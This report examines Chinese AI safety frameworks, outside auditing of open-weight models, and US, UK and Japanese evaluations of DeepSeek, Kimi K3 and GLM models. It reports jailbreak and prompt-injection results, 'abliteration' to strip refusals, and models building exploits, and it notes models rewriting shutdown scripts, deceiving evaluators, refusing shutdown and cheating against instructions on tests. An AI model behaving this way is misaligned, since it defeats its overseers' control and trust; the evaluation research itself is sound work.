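For each serious risk, the framework sets a red line, an outcome the developer must not allow, and a yellow line, an early warning that the model is getting close. One red line in biology is "lowering barriers to acquiring and proliferating harmful biological agents". To measure how close a model is, the framework suggests tests such as WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology. The idea of the two lines goes back to *Towards AI-45° Law* (2024), which proposed the yellow line as an addition to policies like Anthropic's.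 A model below the yellow line would need only basic testing, and one above it would need more rigorous assurance.

How close a model is to a line depends on where it runs, who might misuse it and what it can do. A model that can troubleshoot virus experiments is less dangerous on its developer's monitored servers than on the computer of a group that has downloaded it. The companion adds a fourth factor, society's ability to withstand the harm. If every DNA supplier had to screen its orders, the same model might be safe enough to release.

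The result puts the model in one of three zones.

| Zone | Model on the developer's servers | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Routine deployment, with continuous monitoring | Full release of the weights, with documentation |
| Yellow | Stronger safeguards and controlled deployment | Staged or restricted release |
| Red | Development or deployment stops until the risk falls | Release stops; if the weights are already public, hosting platforms and other users have to respond |

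Open weights cause the most difficulty in the yellow zone. According to Tse and colleagues, version 2.0 relies in that zone on checking who the customers are, filtering API inputs and outputs, and overseeing how people use the model. A developer loses all three safeguards once it publishes the weights. The companion therefore tells developers to treat an open-weight model as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a closed one.

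### When an auditor comes in

Version 2.0's section on internal governance focuses on the developer's "risk committees, review boards, and internal accountability lines". The companion describes these as necessary but insufficient for open-weight models, because they have no control over the people who modify or host a model after release.

The companion recommends different levels of outside checking depending on how a model compares with the best closed models. It recommends "the most intensive pre-release evaluation, third-party audit, and continuous post-release monitoring" for a release that surpasses them, standardised tests and shared safety guidance for one that equals them, and only lighter measures for one well below them.

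On this scale, hardly any Chinese model would need an audit today. Webster put the best open Chinese models roughly six months behind the American ones, so a Chinese developer could follow the recommendation without hiring an auditor. The recommendation would begin to matter if a Chinese open-weight model overtook the closed American models.

Two other passages apply more widely but are less demanding. A developer can release a yellow-zone model through "structured access for vetted researchers and external auditors", but it could instead choose another option, such as gated access or an API. The companion also says that "full auditor access before release" can help find flaws. It recommends this as good practice and sets no minimum period.

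The companion sets a stricter standard for auditors' access. It says that audits of open-weight models "require full access to weights and internal states", which is more than OpenAI reported giving any tester of GPT-5.5. Testing a model with questions and answers shows only the minimum it could do after retraining, so the auditor has to attack the weights as a criminal would. In research that the companion cites, retraining on as few as ten unrelated examples defeated the best methods for making a model forget dangerous knowledge.

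The effect of removing hazardous material from the training data lasts much longer, according to the same document. An auditor who arrives two weeks before release can discover that a model has dangerous knowledge, but the most durable remedy was available only before training began. A developer that wanted an audit to change the model, and not just the release plan, would have to show the auditor its data plans months earlier.

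The companion names no auditors and doesn't say who should pay them or whether they may publish. It neither invites nor excludes foreign auditors. It doesn't require developers to report test results to the Chinese authorities, although it cites the EU's code, under which providers report serious incidents. Both organisations behind it have commercial interests in the subject, since Concordia evaluates models for developers and Z.ai publishes open-weight models.

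The companion also leaves out loss of control, on the grounds that there is no substantial evidence that publishing the weights makes this risk worse. It says it will add the risk if such evidence emerges. Concordia's own assessment of DeepSeek, published the same month, provides some evidence of this, because the model rewrote shutdown scripts far more often without the guardrails that downloaders can leave out.

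### Has any developer adopted it?

Z.ai comes closest, because three of its staff helped write the companion, which uses the release of GLM-5.3 as an example of good practice. Tse and colleagues, citing a statement Z.ai posted on 14 August 2026, write that vetted security partners first evaluated GLM-5.3 in controlled settings. Z.ai then widened access and opened the API, and published the full weights only after finishing its safety evaluations.

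Press accounts of GLM-5.3 had mentioned no outside tester, but outsiders apparently examined this leading Chinese model before its public release. The stated reason was that its abilities could help attackers as well as defenders. The companion doesn't name the partners or say whether they were looking for dangers or trying out the model for their own defensive work. It also doesn't say whether Z.ai would have delayed the release if they had objected.

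Z.ai co-wrote the companion but does not promise in it to follow its advice, which is meant for open-weight developers in general. Earlier in 2026, Z.ai had told the Future of Life Institute that it had published no safety framework of its own.

The wider record shows no adoption by other Chinese companies. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that have published such policies, including South Korea's Naver, the Emirati company G42 and Canada's Cohere, but none from China. The list predates the 2026 revisions by Anthropic and others. The laboratory director's page, which lists the technical report *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2025), says that international AI safety institutions have adopted the work. It doesn't name them, and the framework is meant to govern releases by developers, not safety institutions.

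### The laboratory's tests of other companies' models

Shanghai AI Laboratory has itself applied the framework. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, released in July 2025, covers eight models from Alibaba and DeepSeek and ten from Meta, Mistral, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. None of the models was the laboratory's own, so this was third-party evaluation. The laboratory chose only models that were available before it finished its evaluations on 10 July, which means the work was not pre-deployment testing.

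The laboratory tested seven kinds of risk and found no model beyond a red line. The results by area were less uniform:

- **Cyberattack and uncontrolled AI research:** no model crossed the yellow line.
- **Deception and self-replication:** most models were green, but several reasoning models were yellow.
- **Persuasion and manipulation:** most models were yellow, because they were effective at changing people's or other models' opinions.
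- **Biology and chemistry:** the laboratory could not rule out that most models were yellow.

It also found that newer models scored gradually worse on safety in cyberattack, persuasion and collusion between AI agents.

The persuasion result shows a problem with testing models after release. The laboratory's framework calls for stronger safeguards and controlled deployment for yellow models. But 13 of the 18 models were open-weight, so if most of the 18 were yellow, anyone could already download some of the yellow ones. The laboratory could tell the public about the risk, but it could not apply its framework's remedy to those models.

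Some of the tests ran on Inspect, software that UK AISI built and released for evaluating models. This is a modest form of cooperation, but it means British testers could check part of the laboratory's work without first converting its tests to their own software.

The laboratory updated the report in February 2026. The update is numbered 1.5, but it is a new round of tests, not a new version of the framework. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) covers cyberattack, persuasion, deception, uncontrolled AI research and self-replication. It adds 17 harder hacking scenarios and a method in which one AI system attacks software while another repairs it. It does not cover biology and chemistry, where the laboratory had been least able to give a clear answer in the first report. AI45Lab describes the continuing reports as a way to monitor the latest frontier models, with no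 suggestion that developers submit models to it for clearance.

### What the companies have promised

The safety commitments that CAICT's industry alliance published in December 2024 come closer to binding developers, because companies signed them. In July 2025, CnAISDA released an expanded version, led by CAICT, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. The new version built on the earlier commitments and added international cooperation and protection against the misuse of frontier AI.

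ITHome printed the seven commitments in Chinese and English. Signatories agree to "rigorously test AI models prior to their release or update", using dedicated simulation and red-teaming experts. This timing is more definite than anything in the companion's passages on auditors. But the text doesn't require the experts to come from outside, and the first commitment has each company set up its own teams to assess risks, so a company could keep its promise using only its own staff.

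The commitments don't mention audits, independent evaluators or access for them, and they don't require a company to publish its test results. Signatories promise to disclose their safety practices and each model's abilities and limits, and to tell the public about possible risks. The commitments don't specify what a company must do if a test goes badly.

In the preamble, the signatories accept oversight from "all stakeholders". The Chinese phrase, *shehui gejie*, is broader and means roughly "all sectors of society". But CAICT, a state research institute, is the only body with a stated role in checking compliance. It said it would work with the signatories through disclosure, testing and verification. This could have grown into outside auditing by CAICT, but the text sets no penalty for refusing, and CAICT publishes few results for named models.

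DeepSeek signed in 2024 but was missing from the second round, as Elmgren and colleagues noted. Its absence is weak evidence of its practice, because it later paid for the fullest published outside assessment of a Chinese model, while companies that did sign have named no outside tester.

### The government's framework

The similarly named AI Safety Governance Framework comes instead from TC260, the national committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards, working under the cyberspace regulator. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) reported that TC260 released version 3.0 on 14 September 2026, after versions in 2024 and 2025. Official institutes, universities and companies helped draft it.

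The TC260 framework isn't binding either. Geopolitechs called the first version a governance "toolbox", not a new hard law. But TC260 also writes the standards that companies follow when they file a service with the regulator, so ideas in the framework can end up in rules. In *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을* (2026), the South Korean news site OhmyNews describes the framework leading to national standards, then to rules for each industry and finally to company practice. Ideas can be dropped along the way, as deception and biological weapons were when TC260 turned its 2024 filing requirements into a national standard.

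#### From version 2.0 to 3.0

Version 2.0 refined the list of risks and introduced principles for grading their severity, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, a European report on Chinese standards. The framework also called for "establishing an AI safety assessment system". In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, a Carnegie Endowment analysis, Sheehan and Singer (2025) thought this recommendation especially notable because China would need good evaluators to make frontier AI safer without heavy regulation. They added that the science of measuring AI was immature in China and everywhere else.

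The third version treats AI agents and robots as separate sources of risk, and an appendix covers how to manage an agent throughout its life. Each agent should have its own identity and only the permissions it needs, a person should approve its high-risk actions, and its operator should withdraw its credentials when it is retired. According to OhmyNews, the document also analyses real cases, including models that deceived their evaluators and refused to shut down. Officials who take these cases seriously have a reason to want testers to have access to more than a model's answers.

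TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) also warns in its preface that AI may improve itself at a speed and in a direction that people cannot foresee or control. The filing tests, by contrast, mainly cover content rules.

The change most relevant to outside testing is a section on regulatory sandboxes. In a sandbox, a company tries out a product under supervision before general release, and regulators relax some of the usual rules. OhmyNews reports that the framework provides for entry criteria in each field and conditions under which a company is exempt from liability. By giving legal protection to developers that let evaluators in early, a sandbox could solve the incentive problem that has discouraged outside testing. But regulators would run it, so the evaluators would probably be Chinese bodies they had approved.

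The framework offers less encouragement to foreign auditors. Openness and cooperation is one of its principles, but it also lists supply disruptions caused by some countries' export controls among the inherent safety risks of AI. An appendix on trustworthy AI includes respect for national sovereignty and a right not to be forced to take sides. None of this forbids a foreign audit, but the framework in effect describes CAISI's parent department, which enforces American chip controls, as a source of risk. When Chinese institutions propose international oversight of frontier AI, they tend to look to the United Nations, as a World Internet Conference report did in November 2025, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*.

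#### Standards and draft laws

TC260's framework could lead to a mandatory standard fairly soon. The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reported in September that China had begun drafting a mandatory national standard for the safety of AI agents. Brian Tse, founder and head of Concordia AI and the first-named contributor to the companion, said it would be the first of its kind in the world. The filing standard is only recommended. If the new standard required an outside test, developers of agents would for the first time need one to comply with a Chinese rule on loss of control. It would add little beyond paperwork if it let companies test themselves, as the filing standard does.

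A general AI law is further away. Chinese scholars have drafted several, and Concordia AI covered new expert drafts in its newsletter in October 2026. A team at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences published an early draft in 2023 that would have required a government permit for AI on a "negative list" of high-risk uses. Officials would decide whether a system could go ahead, and an independent auditor would be useful mainly as their adviser.

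Expert drafts have no legal force, and the government has taken a different approach. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* explained that the 2025 revision of the Cybersecurity Law added a provision on AI but created no new binding duties for developers. It described this as part of a strategy of adding AI provisions to existing laws instead of passing a separate AI law. An audit requirement is therefore more likely to come through a standard or a regulator's measure than through a law with its own chapter on auditors.

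### How American developers' frameworks differ

American frameworks are also voluntary, apart from the duties that state laws have recently attached to them. They differ mainly in that each comes from a company and says what that company will do with its own models. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) observes that such company frameworks classify risks by what a model can do, using safety assessments and capability thresholds. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework v2*, for instance, defines catastrophic outcomes in cybersecurity, chemistry and biology, and loss of control. The Shanghai framework has much the same structure, but no company has put its name to the commitments.

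The audit clauses in the American documents are weaker than their reputation suggests. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to commission a third party about once a year to check whether it had followed the policy's main procedures, but not whether its judgments about risk were right. The second version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework promises independent evaluation only when the company decides that a release needs deeper testing and such evaluation is available and feasible. *From Risk Framework to Public Claim* (Samadi, 2026) describes how a concern about a model passes through evaluations, "internal review, and selective disclosure" before the public reads about it. Outsiders are guaranteed a role in few of those steps.

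The companion by Concordia and Z.ai recommends deeper access than either Anthropic's or OpenAI's policy promises. But readers can hold Anthropic to its annual review and ask OpenAI why it thought a particular release needed no outside test. No Chinese developer has yet published a statement about outside auditors that would let readers hold it to account in the same way.

Anthropic has also argued for placing independent monitors inside AI companies, which would come closer to a permanent audit than anything in its policy or OpenAI's. According to The Standard, China has made no such proposal. It relies on duties for developers, state-backed standards, security assessments and outside testing.

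## What testers learn from models already released

Chinese developers publish the weights of many of their best models, so an institute can test them after release without an invitation from developers such as DeepSeek or Z.ai. If that testing is good enough, the lack of early access matters much less than it seems to.

### The case for waiting

A tester who has downloaded the weights needs no permission or contract, has no deadline, and can publish the results without the written approval that OpenAI's early testers need. Most of the Chinese legal problems no longer apply either, because the developer has already sent the weights abroad by publishing them.

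The tester can also keep its questions private. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* points out that people can run open models on their own machines without sending any data to the provider. An institute can therefore ask a model detailed questions about nerve agents without sharing them with a Chinese company.

The provider can't change a downloaded model, so a second laboratory can check the first one's work on the same file. This is harder with a model that stays on its developer's computers. SecureBio, for instance, tested versions of GPT-5.5 that differed slightly from the one the public received.

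Access to the weights is also deeper than the access OpenAI gave its invited testers. On this view, two weeks of early API access would be less useful than the weights Chinese developers already release to everyone.

Not everyone can do this, though. GLM-5.2 has about 750 billion parameters. At one byte each, they fill about 750 gigabytes of memory, more than any single AI chip holds. Government institutes and large companies can afford the necessary servers. A university group may have to use a hosting company's copy, which makes it less sure of what it is testing.

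### CAISI's reports

CAISI has the longest public record of testing Chinese models this way. Its reports have come out faster over time, but none appeared before the public could use the model.

| Model | Public release | CAISI's report | Comparable American model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 (with two later models) | January 2025 | 30 September 2025 | None given |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 6 November 2025 | 12 December 2025 | None given |
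| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | 1 May 2026 | GPT-5, about eight months older |
| GLM-5.2 | 16 June 2026 | 8 July 2026 | GPT-5.2, about six months older |

For the first report, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4 on 19 benchmarks. It ran the weights itself instead of using DeepSeek's API, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Unsafe and Unreliable, Finds NIST-Backed Study*. The best American model solved over 20% more software and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model. The gap in security was much wider. R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, answered 94% of openly malicious requests when CAISI used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on it were 12 times as likely as those built on American models to obey malicious instructions that an attacker had planted in their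 work. In simulations, some of them sent phishing emails or gave away passwords.

These results and the accompanying comparison of political answers could help a company choose a model. They came too late to affect R1's release, since people had already been downloading it for eight months.

CAISI's shorter report on Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking described the model as the most capable from China at the time but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1, particularly in cyber and mathematics. Some of the scores are a little better than that summary suggests. On CVE-Bench, the web-hacking test, CAISI measured 50.5% for Kimi K2 Thinking and 36.7% for V3.1. On one set of mathematics problems, Kimi K2 Thinking scored 93.1%, slightly above GPT-5. But on Cybench, another hacking test, it tied with V3.1 at 40%, while GPT-5 scored 73.5%.

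#### Turning scores into months

By the time it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI was combining its results into a single estimate of how far a model trailed the American frontier. It used item response theory, a method exam designers use to compare students who answer questions of different difficulty. A model with ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability 1 / (1 + e^(δ − θ)), so it has an even chance when the two are equal. CAISI finds the values that best fit all the results and converts them to a scale on which each additional 400 points of ability multiplies the odds of success by ten.

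On that scale CAISI put V4 Pro at 800 and GPT-5.5 at 1,260. The 460-point difference means GPT-5.5's odds of solving any given task are about 14 times better. If V4 Pro would solve a task half the time, GPT-5.5 would solve it about 93% of the time. Among older American models, V4 Pro most resembled GPT-5, and the eight-month estimate comes from that comparison.

By DeepSeek's own figures, V4 Pro matches American models that were only about two months old. DeepSeek's and CAISI's accounts differ mainly because they use different tests. V4 Pro came close to GPT-5.5 on several public tests of science and mathematics, but it scored 44% to GPT-5.5's 78% on PortBench, a private CAISI test of rewriting software in another programming language. On a partly private test of abstract reasoning, it scored 46% to GPT-5.5's 79%. CAISI says it chose its tests before seeing the results, which makes it harder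 to accuse it of picking tests where DeepSeek did badly.

#### GLM-5.2, step by step

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) gives the fullest account of the method. CAISI staff downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and ran them on CAISI's own cloud servers. They used a compressed version that takes half the memory, because Z.ai appeared to serve that version to its customers, and they followed Z.ai's recommended settings.

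They then repeated two tests whose scores Z.ai had published, one in science and one in mathematics, and got matching results. This step matters because a badly configured model can look weaker than it is. GLM-5.2 scored 5 to 10% lower without a prompt that Z.ai recommends for mathematics.

To measure ability, CAISI used versions of GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Anthropic's Mythos Preview with the filters around the model turned off. Every model, including GLM-5.2, kept its trained refusals. To measure safeguards, CAISI tested the American models with their filters on and GLM-5.2 without any filters, as a person who downloaded it would run it.

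GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest open-weight model when Z.ai released it. On ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets in turning known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks, it scored 21.4%, compared with 40.7% for GPT-5.5 and 57.2% for Mythos Preview. CAISI judged its hacking ability similar to that of Opus 4.6, which was then about four months old. CAISI also disputed Z.ai's claim that the model's coding ability fell between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, because GLM-5.2 did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

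GLM-5.2's safeguards did better than DeepSeek's had. None of 31 public attacks hijacked an agent running on the model, and it refused most of 30 plainly malicious cyber requests. But it refused none of ten tasks that asked for working exploits without stating a malicious purpose. It also answered more of the sensitive biology questions than the American models did.

The British results agree reasonably well with CAISI's. On 70 short hacking tasks, UK AISI also found GLM-5.2 comparable to Opus 4.6. On longer simulated attacks, GLM-5.2 was closer to Opus 4.5, which was released nearly seven months before it. UK AISI concluded that leading open-weight models trailed closed ones by four to seven months in hacking, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The two institutes work together and use some of the same software, so this is not fully independent confirmation. But it is the kind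 of repeat testing that open weights are supposed to allow, and outsiders have rarely been able to do it for an unreleased model.

### Problems with the comparisons

The gap in months between release dates probably understates how far Chinese models trail American ones. *GLM-5.3* (2026), an article in the AI research newsletter Interconnects, argues that American companies test finished models for months before releasing them, while Z.ai probably releases its models within days. If so, a Chinese model that matches a six-month-old American product is considerably more than six months behind the best model inside an American company.

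Other weaknesses in the tests make Chinese models look worse than they are. UK AISI says its set-up probably underestimates open models slightly, because it did not tune its methods to them. The safeguards comparison is between an American service with filters and Chinese weights without them. This fairly represents what an attacker with a downloaded copy can do, but it reveals little about Z.ai's own service, which also has filters. CAISI warns that tests through Z.ai's or DeepSeek's API might give different results, especially on safeguards.

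CAISI's cost comparisons have also depended on which American model it chose. In 2025 it reported that an American model cost 35% less than DeepSeek's best for similar performance. In May 2026 it found V4 Pro cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven tests. GPT-5.4 mini was the only American model in that comparison because no other passed CAISI's filter for price and performance.

The tests that best guard against memorised answers are also the hardest for other people to check. PortBench is private, so a researcher at DeepSeek who doubts the 44% figure can't rerun the test. Publishing the questions would let others repeat it, but future models could then train on them.

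The reports also cover less than open weights would allow. CAISI's biology test records whether GLM-5.2 answers and in how much detail, but not whether its answers are correct, so it doesn't show how much the model would help someone make a pathogen. CAISI's report has no tests for loss of control, and UK AISI's published comparison covers only hacking. Outsiders could fill these gaps, as Concordia AI and Fangcun AI have partly done, but they need specialists and money as well as the weights.

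### Kimi K3, tested before its weights came out

Moonshot and Z.ai each used a staged release in the summer of 2026, offering a model online first and publishing the weights later. Kimi K3 came first:

- 16 July: Moonshot opened the model to users and planned to publish its weights by 27 July.
- 23 July: UK AISI and CAISI published a joint assessment of its hacking ability.
- Late July: Moonshot published the weights. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that they came with a custom licence.

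Unusually, two foreign governments published results on a leading Chinese model before anyone could download it. The public was already using the model, so this was not pre-deployment testing, but Moonshot could still have withheld the weights.

UK AISI and CAISI (2026) found Kimi K3 well behind the best American models. On "The Last Ones", a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, it reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models and 11 for GLM-5.2. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. They concluded that the model could attack small, poorly defended company networks by itself if someone directed it and gave it initial access. The simulation has no active defenders, so a real network could be harder to attack.

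On ExploitBench, Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. Kimi K3 achieved arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target, in none of the 41 tasks, while the strongest models achieved it in 20 on average. CAISI had reported a score of 21.4% for GLM-5.2 two weeks earlier, and the joint assessment doesn't explain the change. Differences of a few points between models on this test may therefore mean little.

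Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacks during the tests.

The institutes ran only a selection of their cyber tests because of the "specifics of Kimi K3's hosting setup", which they did not explain. Their overall estimate of the model's hacking ability comes from ExploitBench alone, so it is less certain than their estimates for other models. UK AISI had said it would test Kimi K3 in the same way as GLM-5.2 once the weights were public, which suggests that it considered the hosted model a poor substitute for the weights.

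The joint assessment does not say whether Moonshot cooperated. The institutes didn't need its help, because anyone could use the hosted model, and they report no special access or helpful-only version. There is no evidence that Moonshot invited the test, and no public sign that it changed its plans because of the result. Callahan (2026), in *Kimi K3 Assisted Offensive Cyber Ops 'Without Pushback'*, noted that once the weights were out, the API's protections would not apply to people who hosted the model themselves. Moonshot would have had four days to act on the assessment.

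### GLM-5.3 and its two-week delay

Z.ai also delayed publishing weights, but it gave safety as the reason:

- 14 August: Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 and said it would publish the weights in about two weeks.
- Second half of August: Z.ai opened API access.
- 28 August: Z.ai published the weights.

The concern was the model's hacking ability. Z.ai had deliberately trained it on hacking tasks, but wrote in the model card that the ability "developed faster than we expected". According to 凤凰网's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026), Li Zixuan of Z.ai said the company had added two weeks of comprehensive safety evaluation before it published the weights. Baptista and Chen quote Gabriel Wagner, who knew of no earlier case of a Chinese laboratory publicly justifying such a delay on safety grounds. Wagner works for Concordia AI, which has since worked with Z.ai.

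#### Who tested it

In its launch statement, Z.ai did not name the security partners that were to evaluate the model first, or say that they would carry out the safety evaluations. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article in a newsletter from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes two weeks of safety evaluation "with vetted security partners", which gives them a larger role than Z.ai did.

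*Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026), on ChinaTechNews, reports that Z.ai worked with researchers from Tsinghua and Nankai universities, Tencent's Xuanwu Lab, and Chinese security companies including Qi An Xin, Venustech and DarkNavy. The article calls their work red-teaming, but the result it reports is 2,436 verified flaws in 269 software projects, including Android, Windows and macOS. These partners were using the model to find weaknesses in other people's software. Their results show what the model can do, but not whether anyone checked how easily a criminal could get the same help.

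The flaws came out on launch day, so at least some of these organisations must have had a GLM model before 14 August. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* attributes the discoveries to Z.ai's "GLM models" in general, so some may have come from GLM-5.2. Z.ai began at Tsinghua, so the university is not clearly an independent tester.

It is also unclear how much of a head start the partners had. Axios describes an access tier only for selected partners, while Interconnects reported on launch day that subscribers to Z.ai's coding service could already use the model. CNA's *China's Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests* may explain the difference, since it reports that Z.ai restricted only the most sensitive cyber functions to verified users. If so, the two weeks were a head start on the release of the weights, but not on public use of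 the model.

Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, gives scores on three hacking tests that Z.ai ran itself and names outside companies that measured the model's coding and office work. It doesn't include results from the two weeks of safety evaluation or name an outside safety tester.

The public evidence therefore shows that Z.ai did the safety work, perhaps with help from Chinese security companies. It doesn't show that an independent organisation tested GLM-5.3 for danger before the weights came out, or that one could have delayed their release. Z.ai still gave up two weeks of the attention that an open release brings, which few Chinese developers have done. It used the time partly to strengthen its safeguards, according to CNA.

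### What outsiders found after 28 August

GLM-5.3 is the best evidence for the open-weights argument. Within about two months, at least four organisations outside China had published or described tests of it, and as far as the public record shows, none needed Z.ai's help.

Anthropic reported in September that GLM-5.3 had built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, against 56 for its own Mythos Preview (Kumari, 2026, *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*). Anthropic's researchers also used GLM-5.3 to find unknown flaws in a browser and combine them into an attack that read files from a user's computer when the user visited a malicious page. They removed most of the model's refusals with "abliteration", which alters the weights to suppress refusals, and the model kept most of its ordinary abilities. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, the developer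 of GLM-5.3, and restricts access to its own best hacking model, so it has an interest in showing that open release is dangerous.

But testers with less at stake reached similar conclusions. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks and put it about four months behind the leading American systems, according to the Straits Times article *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*.

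Irregular, which also tests models for OpenAI, ran the published version of GLM-5.3 through 13 attack scenarios. The model completed three at least once and refused none, the strongest result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026).

Japan's AI Safety Institute, part of a government information technology agency, published its own test of GLM-5.3 on 30 October. It found that the model's ability to write attack code was more than double its predecessor's, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). Z.ai had claimed about the same improvement at launch, so this outside test confirmed the developer's most alarming claim about the model.

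### What comes too late or not at all

When outsiders test a model only after its release, the developer can't use their findings to fix or withhold it before people get it. UK AISI found a jailbreak in GPT-5.5 before release, and OpenAI changed its safeguards. Several weeks after people had begun downloading GLM-5.3, Anthropic found that simple techniques got past its safeguards. Z.ai could improve a later version, but not the copies already in use.

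Developers would also have fewer ways to fix problems that early testing finds in an open-weight model than in a closed one. They can't enforce filters or monitoring once the weights are public, and UK AISI notes that people with the weights can often reverse refusal training easily. If a tester finds that an unreleased model is too good at hacking, the developer's useful options are to delay releasing the weights, keep the model behind an API or remove the ability itself. An early warning is most valuable before a decision that nobody can reverse, so open weights make early testing more important, contrary to the open-weights argument.

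Abliteration gives outsiders a rough substitute for a helpful-only version of a model. But they have to make it themselves, and the process may weaken the model, so a poor score might reflect the alteration rather than the model's real limits. CAISI did not test any altered versions. A developer can give testers a ready-made helpful-only version before release.

Testers can also learn very little from weights about how the developer made the model. This mattered when Irregular planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In roughly 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined, the model had drawn on code it remembered, which sometimes gave it an early clue. In separate tests, it repeatedly reproduced code from memory to reach the right answer, even though the researchers had forbidden this. A tester with the training records could check which code the model had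 seen and choose different code, but Irregular didn't have them and had to infer what the model had seen from the transcripts. Even with full records, no tester can be sure of a model's ordinary behaviour, because models may recognise that they are being tested.

The open-weights argument doesn't apply to closed models such as Alibaba's Qwen3-Max and ByteDance's best Doubao models, which outsiders can test but can't run themselves or alter. China's draft export rules could keep more models closed by requiring a licence to publish the largest models' weights.

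Outsiders also can't see how a company uses a model internally before release. This may matter little in China for now. If Z.ai does release its models within days of finishing them, its staff have little time to use a model before outsiders can. At OpenAI, by contrast, many teams were already using GPT-5.5 before outside testing finished. The lack of information would matter more if Chinese companies began to hold models back, as Z.ai did for two weeks.

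American policy also relies on testing open models after release. The White House's voluntary framework, under which the government reviews some closed frontier models for cyber risk before release, so far does not cover open-source models, according to The Next Web.

### Why nobody can recall published weights

Model weights are ordinary files, so deleting the original or taking down its Hugging Face page doesn't affect copies already on private computers. The model runs without contacting its developer, so the developer can't shut it off remotely. By contrast, OpenAI can withdraw GPT-5.5 from everyone at once, because every user depends on OpenAI's servers.

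The copies also change. GLM-5.3's page on Hugging Face links to 37 compressed versions and three retrained ones made from the original. It also shows about 410,000 downloads in a month, though one user can be counted many times. A developer that found a fault would have to persuade all these users to replace their copies, and people who wanted the fault would keep theirs.

Z.ai acknowledged at launch that it could not control how people modified or used GLM-5.3 after publication. The model's licence requires a company with annual revenue above $10 billion to undergo a security review before offering the model to others as a service. This requirement might influence a large cloud provider, but a criminal group will ignore it.

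Publishing a model also has benefits that are just as hard to undo. When OpenAI's own test agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in 2026, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate because American models' safeguards kept them from helping. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can then stop millions. Papadatos, of the safety group SaferAI, told The Next Web that this was overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can adapt.
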